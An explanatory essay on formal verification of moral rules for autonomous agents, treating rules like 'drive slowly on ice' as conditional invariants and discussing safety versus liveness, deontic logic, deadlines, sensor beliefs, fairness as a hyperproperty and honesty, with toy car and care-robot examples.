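# Moral rules as conditional safety properties: specification and verification for autonomous agents

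## What are runs, invariants and safety properties?

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system's design meets a precise requirement, called its specification. The practice began with computer programs. A standard reason for it, given in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), is that when several processes run at the same time, their steps can interleave in too many orders for testing to cover them all. The problem is worse for an autonomous agent such as a self-driving car, because changes in traffic and weather also interleave with the steps of its software.

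Some moral and legal rules have the form "in context C, the agent must satisfy P". For example, a car on an icy road must drive slowly. A designer can write a rule of this form as a formula about the situations the agent passes through, then check the agent's design against the formula. The concepts needed for this come from logic and program verification, and a simplified example of a car is enough to define them.

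### A car with three variables

A state assigns a value to every variable of a system. The toy car has three variables, which are the weather (dry, rain or ice), the lane (left or right) and the speed (0 to 130 km/h in steps of 10). That makes 3 × 2 × 14 = 84 states, and "rain, right lane, 50 km/h" is one of them.

A transition system consists of the set of states, a starting state, and a relation that fixes which states can follow which. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, used this definition for ordinary software but noted that it also fits programs driving robots, and even biological systems, provided that they change in discrete steps. The toy car starts in dry weather, in the right lane, at a standstill. At each step the weather may change to anything, the speed may rise or fall by 10 km/h or stay the same, and the car may switch lanes if it is moving.

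Two designs of this car will be useful. The free car obeys only the limits just given and can reach all 84 states. The capped car's software also prevents it from accelerating once it is doing 80, so it can reach only 54 states. The other 30, which have a speed of 90 or more, are still in the model, but the capped car can never reach them.

A run is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one execution. Theorists usually treat runs as infinite, so Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent a finite execution as an infinite one by repeating its last state forever. They define a property as a set of runs, the ones that are acceptable. A design satisfies the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

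A design fails if even one of its runs is unacceptable, however improbable that run is, because the definition covers every run and the model has no probabilities. Baier and Katoen (2008) prove in *Principles of Model Checking* that if all the runs of one design are also runs of another, the first satisfies every property that the second satisfies. Any property an engineer proves for the free car therefore also holds for the capped car, with no further proof needed.

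But a property of this kind concerns what happens in a run and leaves out what could have happened instead. Baier and Katoen give the example of two drinks machines. After taking a coin, one machine picks soda or beer by itself. The other has a button for each drink and blocks one of the buttons. Both produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so no property of runs distinguishes them.

### Safety and liveness

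Lamport divided the properties worth proving into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, for instance that the car never exceeds 80 km/h. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that the car eventually drives off.

Alpern and Schneider defined the difference precisely, in terms of what a finite part of a run can settle. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Once the car has done 90, nothing it does later can make "never exceeds 80" true. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it. "Eventually moves" is a liveness property, because a car that has stood still for a thousand steps may still drive off at the next one.

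A requirement with a deadline is a safety property, even though it requires something to happen. If the rule is "The car drives off within ten steps", the violation is complete and visible after ten steps at a standstill. The distinction between safety and liveness matters in practice because a device monitoring a car on the road can detect a broken safety property at a definite moment but can never detect a broken liveness property.

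Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "the car stays in the right lane until it reaches 60 km/h" has a safety part (the car does not use the left lane before it has reached 60) and a liveness part (it reaches 60 at some point). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property that together are equivalent to it. For a property P, the safety part S contains every run whose finite beginnings can each be completed into a run in P. The liveness part L contains the runs in P and all the runs outside S. The runs in both S and L are therefore exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If no continuation is in P, then every continuation is outside S and so belongs to L.

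One proves a safety property by showing that each step preserves some condition, and a liveness property by finding a quantity that shrinks with each step but cannot shrink forever.

Safety properties alone are easy to satisfy. A car that never leaves its parking space obeys every speed limit. Baier and Katoen make the same point about programs that compete for a shared resource. Nobody wants an algorithm that never lets any program use the resource, even though it ensures that no two use it at once.

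### Invariants

The simplest safety properties are invariants. An invariant is a condition on single states that must hold in every state the system can reach. "The speed is at most 80" is an invariant of the capped car but not of the free one. Every invariant is a safety property because a run that breaks it has a first state where the condition fails, and nothing later in the run can undo that failure.

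Not every safety property is an invariant. Baier and Katoen give the example of a cash machine that must pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. Whether the customer did so cannot be determined from the state "money is coming out" alone. The same is true of the requirement that the toy car keep out of the left lane until it has reached 60. If the car is doing 50 in the left lane, one needs its history to tell whether it moved there too early or was doing 70 a moment ago and slowed down.

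There is a standard way round this, which is to put the history into the state. Add a fourth variable, *reached60*, which starts out false and becomes true for good when the car first does 60. The requirement is now an invariant: whenever the car is in the left lane, *reached60* is true. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, notes that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. So a method that handles only invariants covers more ground than it seems to, at the price of a larger model. (One yes-or-no variable doubles the toy car's 84 combinations to 168.)

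### Four temporal operators

Temporal logic is a notation for properties of runs. Philosophers devised it to reason about tense, and Pnueli applied it to programs, using the operators F and G. Linear temporal logic, the version now most common in computer science, also has X and U. Each operator describes some state in a run and the states after it.

| Formula | True in a state when | Driving sentence |
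|---|---|---|
| G p ("always") | p holds in that state and in all later ones | The car never exceeds 80: G(speed ≤ 80) |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds in that state or in some later one | The car sooner or later drives off: F(speed > 0) |
| X p ("next") | p holds in the state immediately after | At the next step the car is in the right lane: X(lane = right) |
| p U q ("until") | q holds in that state or a later one, and p holds in every state before that | The car stays in the right lane until it reaches 60: (lane = right) U (speed ≥ 60) |

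A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true in the run's first state, and a design satisfies a formula if all its runs do. An invariant is any formula of the form G p in which p concerns a single state.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, philosophers usually exclude the present from the future, while computer scientists usually include it. The table follows the computer scientists, so F(speed = 0) is true at the start of every run of the toy car, because the car begins at a standstill.

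Operators can be nested, and moving the brackets can change a formula's meaning. The arrow → means "if … then". The formula G(speed > 0 → F(speed = 0)) requires that whenever the car is moving, it later comes to a stop. A speed limit in the rain could be written in at least three ways. G(weather = rain → speed ≤ 80) applies the limit in every rainy state, which is what a traffic authority would mean. G(weather = rain → G(speed ≤ 80)) applies the limit permanently from the first rainy state onward. Without the outer G, weather = rain → G(speed ≤ 80) depends on the weather in the first state alone. The toy car starts in dry weather, so all its runs satisfy this formula, however fast it later drives in the rain.

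### "If … then" in logic

That last formula is true because its condition is false, which confuses many newcomers. The arrow stands for material implication, so C → P means the same as "not C, or P". It is false only when C is true and P is false, so it is true whenever C is false, whatever P may be.

Of the toy car's 84 states, the 10 rainy ones with a speed of 90 or more violate "weather = rain → speed ≤ 80". The other 74 satisfy it, but in 56 of those the weather is not rainy, so the speed doesn't matter. A car that never meets rain satisfies the rule however fast it drives. It also satisfies "if it rains, drive at exactly 130", although no car in the rain could satisfy both rules.

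For programs this is usually harmless and often exactly what the engineer wants. Pnueli expressed the absence of division by zero as the property that, at all times, if the program is at a division instruction, the divisor is not zero. The divisor's value doesn't matter at other times. Formulas of the form G(C → P), called conditional invariants, are therefore as old as the use of temporal logic in computing, and the rule for icy roads has the same form.

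### Obligation

Everything so far describes what a system does, whereas deontic logic deals with obligation and permission. Logicians modelled its operator O, "it is obligatory that", on the operator for necessity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) points out that what is necessary is true, while people can and do violate obligations. O(speed ≤ 80) therefore implies nothing about how fast the car is going.

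Logicians write an obligation that depends on circumstances as O(p|q), read "p is obligatory when q". The rain rule becomes O(speed ≤ 80 | weather = rain). The bar resembles the one in conditional probability, and logicians use it because combining a plain O with material implication does not work. Ernst Mally tried that combination in 1926, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* counts similar attempts by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 as failures.

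Suppose the toy car ought to keep out of the left lane. "The car is not in the left lane" implies "if the car is in the left lane, it is doing 130", since the condition is then false. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. This gives the wrong result that the car ought to see to it that, if it is in the left lane, it is doing 130. Moving the O inside the conditional doesn't help, because "weather = rain → O(speed = 130)" is true on every dry day.

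The same sentence in a traffic code can give a conditional invariant, G(weather = rain → speed ≤ 80), and a conditional obligation, O(speed ≤ 80 | weather = rain). If a car drives at 100 in the rain, the invariant is false of its run, but the obligation can still be true.

### Searching and proving

Model checking, an automatic search, is one of the two main ways to find out whether a design satisfies a formula. To check an invariant, as Baier and Katoen describe it, a program starts from the initial state, follows every transition, and tests the condition in each state it reaches. If the condition fails in some state, the program returns the path to that state as a counterexample. For the free car and the rain rule, a shortest counterexample has ten states. The car accelerates to 80 in dry weather, and rain starts at the step that takes it to 90. For the capped car, the program checks all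 54 reachable states and finds no violation. The search time is proportional to the number of reachable states and transitions, so the method is practical only when that number is manageable. This basic form of the search also requires a finite model.

Theorem proving derives the result by logical inference, without listing states. Lamport reduced the proof of an invariant to two tasks: show that the condition holds at the start, and show that any step from a state where it holds leads to another such state. The second task covers states that the system never reaches, so a true invariant can fail it. The rain rule fails it for the capped car because "dry, 100 km/h" satisfies the rule, but if rain begins while the car holds its speed, the next state violates it. No run of the capped car reaches that dry state, but the proof needs a stronger condition to rule it out. "The speed is at most 80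 in any weather" passes both tasks and implies the rain rule. Finding such a condition takes insight and can be most of the work in a realistic design. However, the same proof works even if the speed can be any real number, in which case checking the states one by one would never end.

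## How is a moral rule written as a conditional invariant?

For decades, computer scientists discussed formal verification mostly among themselves. In *When Formal Systems Kill*, Abramson and Pike (2011) asked ethicists to join the discussion, and in particular to work out when a programmer has a moral duty to prove that software is correct. A computer manipulates symbols by exact rules, so a proof can cover every possible input, given certain assumptions about the computer's surroundings. An engineer can build a wing to bear one and a half times its expected load, but software has no similar safety margin, because changing a single 1 to a 0 can reverse the result.

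Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon worked out how to represent a moral rule as a formal property. Their 2016 paper, *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, credits the idea to Abramson and Pike, who wrote about the duties of people who make software but did not turn any moral rule into a formula.

### Mermet and Simon's definition

Mermet and Simon define a moral rule as one that describes which states of a system count as good or bad in a given context. They write it as context → P, where P is a condition on variables that the agent knows. An agent that keeps the rule satisfies the conditional invariant G(context → P). They give three examples for a self-driving car:

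| Rule | Formula | Mermet and Simon's label |
|---|---|---|
| At most 130 km/h on a highway | lane = highway → speed ≤ 130 | Safety property |
| At most 30 km/h on ice | weather = ice → speed ≤ 30 | Moral rule of caution |
| At least 80 km/h on a highway | lane = highway → speed ≥ 80 | Moral rule of respect for other drivers |

Here "lane" means the kind of road, not the left or right lane, as it did in the toy car example. On an icy highway, no speed satisfies both moral rules, so Mermet and Simon add a priority rule that determines which one takes precedence.

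They also propose a stricter format, which a program can process more easily:

{(when, {(variable, allowed set)})}

A rule in this format is a set of clauses. Each clause pairs a condition with one or more variables, and gives each variable the set of values it may take while the condition holds. The ice rule has one clause with one variable:

{(weather = ice, {(speed, {0…30})})}

The allowed values need not be numbers. In another of their examples, an agent controls one of two traffic lights at a crossroads. When the other light is green or orange, the agent's own light must be orange or red: {(tl2 ∈ {green, orange}, {(tl1, {orange, red})})}. A program can compare two rules in this format by intersecting their sets. The sets for the icy highway, {0…30} and {80…130}, have no value in common. *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA* (Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, 2017)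 later added a label for the moral value behind each rule, such as prudence for the rule about ice.

Mermet and Simon admit that the format is limited because it gives each variable its own set of allowed values, independently of the others. A car is more likely to skid the more sharply it turns, so a better ice rule might be weather = ice → speed + angle/2 ≤ 40, where the angle measures how far the car is turning away from straight ahead. This rule allows a speed of 40 at an angle of 0 and a speed of 20 at an angle of 40. Separate sets for speed and angle that include all these values would also allow a speed of 40 at an angle of 40, where speed + angle/2 is 60.

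A designer could avoid this problem by moving the angle into the condition and writing one clause for each angle, such as a speed of at most 30 when the angle is 20 and at most 20 when it is 40. But this treats the steering as given and adjusts only the speed, when steering less sharply might also work. This restriction applies only to the stricter format. In context → P, P can link as many variables as the designer likes.

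### Choosing the vocabulary

Abramson and Pike point out that writing a requirement in mathematics raises questions its authors had not considered. The seemingly clear requirement "The device multiplies two numbers" doesn't specify what happens when the result is too large to store, and "Drive slowly on icy roads" leaves even more unspecified.

Formalizing the rule first requires definitions of "icy" and "slowly". Mermet and Simon use the weather as their variable, but ice can stay on a bridge long after the sky has cleared, so a variable for the road surface would be closer to the English. They also chose 30 km/h as the figure for "slowly". *Adapter sa conduite 3*, a leaflet from the French government's traffic information service, Bison Futé, lists a lower limit for wet motorways (110 km/h instead of 130), but its only advice on speed for ice is to adapt it to the state of the road.

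Researchers who formalize traffic rules routinely choose numerical thresholds for vague conditions. In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) describe a system that corrects a self-driving car's planned path when the car is about to break a rule. One of the Chinese regulations they use requires fog lights and hazard lights "on a foggy day". They measure fog on a scale from 0 to 1 and write the rule as G(fog ≥ 0.5 → fog lights and hazard lights on). In *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) suggest taking such thresholds from experts or statistics.

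Sometimes the model lacks the variables needed to define a word in the rule. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) deals with a rule against overtaking on the right except in congested traffic. Its model leaves out the speeds of other vehicles, which are needed to define congestion, so the formula uses a signal called CONGESTED that another part of the car's software is assumed to supply. The formula is precise, but whoever programs that other part must still decide what counts as congestion.

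### Where the context begins and ends

The condition C has to cover the cases the rule is meant for and no others. In Mermet and Simon's example, the minimum speed conflicts with the ice rule. But the French government explained, in answer to a written question from the deputy Valérie Rosso-Debord, that the country's 80 km/h minimum applies only in the leftmost lane of a motorway, when traffic is flowing freely and the weather allows sufficient grip and visibility. An icy road presumably fails the grip condition, so the conflict disappears when the formula includes the full legal context. The example still works as a simple illustration of a conflict, but a designer who meets one like it should first check whether the formula leaves out part of the context.

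A badly written exception can make a moral rule dangerous. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a care robot that must call the emergency services within four minutes of finding its user on the floor, unless the user does not assent. The exception is meant to respect the user's autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when the user needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the exception to responsive users. The robot then needs a way to check whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

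The word "unless" is ambiguous. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) argue that "A unless B" requires A when B is false, but leaves open what happens when B is true. A speaker can say "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" and add "but if she is in Rome she may still attend remotely" without contradiction, so the first sentence doesn't rule out her attending from Rome. On their reading, "drive slowly on ice unless the road has been gritted" becomes G(ice ∧ not gritted → speed ≤ 30), which leaves gritted roads to other rules. Many readers, however, will conclude that the car may drive fast on a gritted road. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends replacing "unless" with a chain of "if … then … else", which makes the rule's author state what happens in each case.

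No author can list every exception to a moral rule in advance. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that rules cannot cover every conceivable set of circumstances, and they say that deciding when a set of exceptions is sufficient is an open problem.

### States and actions

"Drive slowly" describes a state, while "brake" describes an action that takes the agent from one state to another. A formula about single states cannot express every rule about actions, as the example of a red light shows.

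Liu and colleagues formalise a Chinese regulation under which a red signal prohibits vehicles in that lane from proceeding. Their formula is, in effect, G(light = red → the car is not past the stop line). Now compare two cars, assuming that a state records only the colour of the light and the car's position:

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful car | green, before the line | green, past the line | red, past the line |
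| Unlawful car | red, before the line | red, before the line | red, past the line |

The lawful car crosses the line on green and is still in the junction when the light turns red. It is then in the same state, "red, past the line", as the car that crossed on red. A formula about single states that forbids this state wrongly counts the lawful car as a violator, while one that permits it misses the real violation, because the unlawful car's other states are all permissible.

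The law forbids crossing the line, and crossing involves two states, so the formula needs the operator X ("next"):

G(light = red ∧ position = before → X(position = before))

The lawful car satisfies this formula and the unlawful one violates it. Bonnet and colleagues use a prime for the same purpose. It marks a variable's value after a step, so x′ > x means "x increases". They use this notation to describe what an agent's goals achieve, but their format for moral rules only lists allowed values, so a designer would need an extra variable to store the car's previous position, much like *reached60* in the toy car.

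If the light is red and a car that is not turning right is less than 2 metres from the stop line, Sun and colleagues' formula instead requires its speed to fall below 0.5 m/s at some moment in the next three seconds. They chose these numbers to make the law less vague. But a car that reaches the 2-metre mark at 5 m/s and brakes evenly to a stop over three seconds travels 7.5 metres, so it satisfies the formula even though it runs the light and stops about 5.5 metres past the line. The formula also requires cars turning right to be moving within two seconds. The regulation allows them to pass a red light if they hinder nobody but doesn't require it, so a driver who prefers to wait would violate the formula but not the regulation.

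### Now or soon

The toy car can change its speed by only 10 km/h per step, and ice can appear at any step. There are at least three ways to write a rule for how quickly the car must slow down when it meets ice. In the table, F≤10 means "now or within the next ten steps", and speed′ is the speed after the next step.

| Version | Formula | What the toy car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow at all times on ice | G(weather = ice → speed ≤ 30) | Never exceed 30 in any weather, unless it can foresee ice |
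| Slow within a deadline | G(weather = ice → F≤10(speed ≤ 30)) | Meet ice at 130, then brake; later speed up and slow down again |
| Brake on ice | G(weather = ice → speed′ ≤ max(30, speed − 10)) | Meet ice at 130, then brake until it reaches 30 and stay there |

Mermet and Simon's version, which has no deadline, looks the most natural. It is extremely demanding for a car that gets no warning, because the car must already be doing 30 or less when the ice appears. Adding a deadline fixes this but creates a loophole. On a road that stays icy, the car can repeatedly accelerate from 30 to 80 and return to 30 without ever being more than ten steps away from a speed of 30. The braking version closes the loophole by regulating each step.

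Someone who thinks drivers should slow down before reaching the ice will find the braking version too lenient, since it allows the car to arrive at 130. They could keep the strict version and give the car a warning, for instance by adding a second rule that sets a moderate speed limit when the temperature is near freezing.

Calinescu and colleagues write rules with deadlines, in the form "when *event* and *condition* then *response* within *time*". An event happens at an instant, such as a smoke alarm going off, while a condition depends on values that the agent can read whenever it needs them, such as whether the user is busy. Someone writing a rule about ice in this notation has to decide whether ice is an event, which triggers one response when it appears, or a condition that lasts.

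### Facts and beliefs

So far "weather = ice" has meant that there is ice, but a car can respond only to ice it detects. Suppose we add a variable to the toy car, *detected*, which is true when its sensors report ice. The rule can then apply when there is ice, G(weather = ice → speed ≤ 30), or when the car believes there is ice, G(detected → speed ≤ 30).

Mermet and Simon's definition refers to "variables known by agents", which fits the belief version. That version is easier to prove because it depends only on how the software responds to its inputs, but a car with no working sensors satisfies it at any speed. The factual version rules out such a car, but software alone cannot guarantee it.

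An assumption about the sensors connects the belief version of the rule to the factual one. If the sensors never miss ice, then G(weather = ice → detected) is true, and together with the belief version it implies the factual version. False alarms don't affect the proof, though they will sometimes make the car drive slowly on a dry road. Sun and colleagues make a stronger assumption for REDriver, that all the sensor data the car receives is accurate. Abramson and Pike warn that assumptions about a system's surroundings may hold only with a certain probability. In that case the system's correctness is also only probable, even if the proof is flawless.

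The belief version is often better for judging whether a driver is to blame, since nobody can slow down for ice they had no means of noticing. A rule meant to prevent accidents should instead depend on whether there is actually ice on the road.

### Acting for a reason

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, offer a philosophical argument for why moral rules should have the form "if C, then P". All behaviour has physical causes, but they count it as action only if the agent's reasons also explain it. Someone who acts for reasons has adopted a conditional, "if these reasons apply, do this", which Hooker and Kim call an action plan and write as C ⇒ A. A shoplifter's plan might be "I would like a new watch, and I can get away with stealing one ⇒ I will steal the watch".

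They regard the programmer, rather than any present machine, as the agent in the full sense. The programmer must be able to justify the rules he or she puts into the machine.

The symbol ⇒, unlike material implication (→), means that the agent takes C to be a sufficient reason for A. A car whose designer never thought about ice satisfies "weather = ice → speed ≤ 30" on every dry day, but "ice ⇒ slow down" holds only for an agent that treats ice as a reason to slow down.

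Hooker and Kim also require a plan to be as general as the agent's real reasoning. They imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren when there is no emergency because he is late for an appointment with his boss. If he would do the same when late to pick up his children, his reason is that it is important to be on time, and the boss is not part of it.

This matters for their test of whether a plan is ethical, which requires that the agent can rationally believe the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. If all ambulance drivers used their sirens whenever they were in a hurry, the city would crack down and the driver could no longer get away with it. A plan that mentioned only appointments with the boss would pass, because that situation is rare.

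The same requirement helps someone choose the context of a moral rule. If the reason to drive slowly on ice is that tyres lose their grip, "weather = ice" is too narrow, because packed snow and spilled oil have the same effect.

However, the argument only partly supports conditional invariants. An action plan ends in an action, so it is more like the braking version of the ice rule than "speed ≤ 30". An invariant also concerns only what the car does, whatever the reason. A car whose failing engine cannot push it past 30 satisfies the ice rule on every road, although ice has nothing to do with its speed.

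## How does a moral rule differ from an ordinary safety property?

Mermet and Simon call the limit of 130 km/h on a highway a safety property and the limit of 30 km/h on ice a moral rule. Both are conditional invariants that cap the speed, and every invariant is a safety property, so the ice rule is a safety property too. A reader couldn't tell from the formulas alone which one is the moral rule, and a model checker searches for violations of both in the same way.

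### Correct execution

According to Mermet and Simon, an engineer can be sure that a system executes correctly without checking a moral rule. The engineer must prove the rule only if the agent will work in a system where people expect it to hold. On this account, a car that speeds on ice still functions properly, and the rule against doing so matters only in systems "in which preservation of life is considered".

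Their example doesn't support this. A car doing 140 on a dry, empty highway also functions properly, since its engine, brakes and software all work, and it has only broken the law, whereas a car doing 100 on ice may well kill someone. Abramson and Pike call a computer application safety-critical if its failure may kill people, and by that standard the ice limit has the better claim to be a safety requirement. Pnueli's ban on division by zero is a clearer case of something a program needs to run at all, unlike either speed limit.

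Correctness also depends on the specification. A car that breaks the ice rule is incorrect by definition once a designer writes that rule into the specification, while a car doing 140 is correct if the designer leaves out the highway limit.

Defining correct execution as achieving the agent's purpose would not distinguish the ice rule from the highway limit. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly describes social, legal and ethical rules as ways of responding to particular circumstances that leave the system's overall objectives open. The ice rule fits that description, but so does the highway limit, since it doesn't determine the car's destination.

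Mermet and Simon also say that breaking a moral rule can be "a normal situation", as when someone steals because of hunger. But speed limits have exceptions too, and *Governing Governance* (2017), a work on formal models of institutions, mentions an agent that needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. In both cases, a designer can either write the exception into the context, so that the hungry thief or the emergency driver violates nothing, or keep the rule simple and let a priority rule override it.

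### Violations that break nothing

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that obligations and prohibitions differ from other constraints because an agent can violate them "without breaking the systems in which they appear". The violation puts the agent in an illegal state but creates no contradiction. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, similarly distinguishes norms from physical constraints. Concrete barriers stop a car, but a car can physically drive through a red light. If it does, the prohibition still applies and a sanction may follow.

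Norms can be violated, which distinguishes them from the laws of physics but not from safety requirements. In the toy car, the limit of 10 km/h on each change of speed is part of the transition relation, so no run can break it. "The speed never exceeds 80" is a requirement, and the free car breaks it in many runs. Every safety property worth checking can be violated by some design, because otherwise there would be no point in checking it.

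Norms often come with instructions for what to do after a violation. Wieringa and Meyer, in *Actor-Oriented Specification of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints*, give the example of a library that should send a reminder if a book isn't returned within the required three weeks. (Governatori doubts that temporal logic can represent such follow-up duties properly.) But engineers also plan for technical failures. Sifakis, for instance, expects a car with a failed sensor to compensate for it or request maintenance.

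### A difference of status

"Moral" is better understood as describing a requirement's status, meaning why people demand it and what follows if the agent breaks it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) characterises norms this way, as requirements that rest on values or reasons and have a designated mechanism for monitoring and sanctioning violations. The ice limit can then be both a safety property, because of its form, and a moral rule, because of the reason behind it.

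*Deontic database constraints, violation and recovery* formalises this idea for database rules, using one operator for what is necessary in all states and another for what is necessary in all ideal states. The toy car's speed is at most 130 in all 84 of its states, so that limit is necessary in the first sense. If the limit of 80 in the rain is treated as a norm, the 10 states that break it are classed as less than ideal, and the limit is necessary in the second sense. The formula for the limit is the same whether or not it is treated as a norm.

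Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, argue that deontic logic becomes necessary as soon as one must distinguish explicitly between what ought to be the case and what is. Their example is the library regulations at Imperial College, which would be of little use if written as though every borrower obeyed them. An engineer who only wants to know whether a design ever breaks a rule can do without this distinction.

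Mermet and Simon's moral rules are optional in the sense that a designer proves them only for systems where people expect them, but the rules can still be strict in those systems. Calinescu and colleagues propose a development process in which an agent that fails verification against its social, legal and ethical rules isn't deployed. They regard cancelling such a project as a good outcome.

A designer must also choose between making violations impossible, which researchers call regimentation, and responding to them when they occur. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimentation as making some of a model's runs inaccessible. The capped car's software does this to every run in which the car exceeds 80. The drawback is that the car cannot go faster even to get a dying passenger to hospital.

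The free car can break the speed limit, but then something has to register the violation. Suppose the car has a variable *logged*, which is true when it is recording a violation. The designer can then prove G(weather = rain ∧ speed > 80 → logged), which is itself a conditional invariant. It means that the car is recording a violation whenever it drives faster than 80 in the rain. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a model with two stores for this kind of information, one for the norms and their sanctions and one for the history of sanctions and their outcomes.

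A run breaks the rain rule whether the car drove at 90 or 130, but records can also show how serious the violation was. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) adds penalties to traffic rules so that an agent choosing among plans that each break a rule can prefer the one with the lowest penalty.

Some rules vary from place to place. A designer can put the place into the context, as in G(country = France ∧ lane = highway → speed ≤ 130), or keep the rules separate from the rest of the software. Calinescu and colleagues choose separate guardrails, which monitor the agent's decisions and constrain its actions, because engineers can update them without fully retraining the agent. They add that some users' preferences may become known only once the agent is in use. When a rule changes, the old proof still applies if the new rule is weaker. A proof that a car never exceeds 110 also covers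 a limit of 130, but a limit of 90 requires a new proof.

### A duty to help

Some moral rules differ in form from the ice rule. Suppose a care robot has a duty to get help for anyone who has fallen, with no time limit, written as G(fallen → F(call for help)). This is a liveness property, so a robot that has left someone on the floor for three days has not yet violated it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar example, a guarantee that every request for service eventually gets a response.

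A deadline turns the duty into a safety property. Calinescu and colleagues give their care robot four minutes to call after its user falls, and they imagine a design that mistakenly gives priority to finishing the current task. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the verification tool returns a run in which five one-minute clock ticks pass before the robot calls. With an extra variable that counts the minutes from the fall to the call, the rule becomes an invariant, G(waiting ≤ 4).

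This only works if time keeps passing. Suppose a model allows the clock to stop at three minutes while the robot keeps taking steps. A run in which the robot never calls breaks the rule, but no finite part of that run proves it, because the robot could still call with the clock at three minutes. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains that a requirement to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of safety because of the implicit "liveliness" of time.

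Adding a deadline also changes the duty. A robot violates the four-minute formula whether it calls after five minutes or never calls, although never calling is far worse and the person still needs help in the fifth minute. An engineer can distinguish the two cases by keeping both formulas, with and without the deadline, and checking them separately, because only a robot that never calls violates the one without the deadline.

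### Non-discrimination

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to a woman who earns €30,000 a year. That run alone doesn't show whether the program discriminates, because the answer also depends on what it would do with an otherwise identical application from a man. *FairQuant* (2024), which deals with neural networks, uses this comparison to define individual fairness. A program f is individually fair if f(x) = f(x′) for all inputs x and x′ that differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender or race.

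No set of acceptable runs can express this requirement, because a run in which the program refuses the woman is acceptable if the program would also refuse the man, and unacceptable otherwise. Clarkson and Schneider therefore introduce hyperproperties, which are sets of sets of runs. Each set in a hyperproperty represents one acceptable system, so the requirement applies to the system as a whole.

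Individual fairness is still close to a safety property, because two finite runs are enough to refute it. Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties of this type 2-safety. They prove that an engineer can reduce any of them to an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side. For the loan program, the result is:

G(the applications differ only in gender ∧ both copies have decided → the decisions are the same)

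This is a conditional invariant again, except that each state is now a pair of states. *CertiFair* (2022) applies the same idea to neural networks by joining two copies of a network into one that takes a pair of inputs. The disadvantage is that pairing squares the number of states, so two copies of the 84-state toy car have 84 × 84 = 7,056 states.

A program can pass this test and still disadvantage a group. If it decides by postcode, changing only the race on an application makes no difference, but its decisions can still favour one race over another because people of different races tend to live in different areas. Group fairness instead compares how often the program approves members of each group. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) gives the example of a program that says yes to 40% of minority applicants and 70% of majority applicants. Checking group fairness requires calculating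 probabilities, so comparing a single pair of runs is not enough. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, a limit on the mean response time across all runs. No finite set of slow runs can prove that a system breaks this limit, because enough fast runs could bring the mean back down.

Ordinary properties still hold when an engineer removes some of a design's runs, as in capping the free car, but a hyperproperty such as a duty of confidentiality may not. Clarkson and Schneider give an abstract example, adapted here to a clinic. A program answers the question "Is my neighbour a patient here?" by choosing arbitrarily between "yes", "no" and the truth. Both answers are possible whatever the truth is, so neither proves whether the neighbour is a patient. If the engineer removes the runs with arbitrary answers, the program always reveals the truth. Individual fairness is a hyperproperty that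 does still hold, because removing runs cannot create a pair of runs with different decisions.

### Lying and intention

Mermet and Simon formalise a rule against lying with an example about arranging a meeting. Agent C turns down a proposed day and has to give agent A a reason. The possible reasons include being ill and having a date with A's wife. One variable holds C's true reason and another holds the reason C gives, so honesty is the ordinary invariant that the two variables are always equal.

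This works because the designer has given C a variable for what it takes to be true. For example, a car might report road conditions to the cars behind it. If it reports a clear road because its sensor missed the ice, the report is false but isn't a lie. If the sensor detected the ice, the same report is insincere. To check a rule about accuracy, we must compare the report with the actual road conditions, while for a rule about sincerity we must compare it with *detected*, the variable for what the sensors have found.

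Comparing two variables doesn't catch someone who misleads by telling the truth. If C is ill and also has a date with A's wife, "I am ill" is true, but C may say it to deceive A. Mermet and Simon's model excludes this case by giving C only one true reason.

They also mention the doctrine of double effect, but only as an example of a more complex rule. Under this doctrine, causing harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good can be permissible, even if causing the same harm intentionally would be wrong. Suppose two doctors give dying patients the same dose of morphine. One wants to relieve pain and knows that the drug may shorten the patient's life, while the other wants to shorten the patient's life. The doses and their effects could be identical, so no formula about them can permit one doctor's action and forbid the other's.

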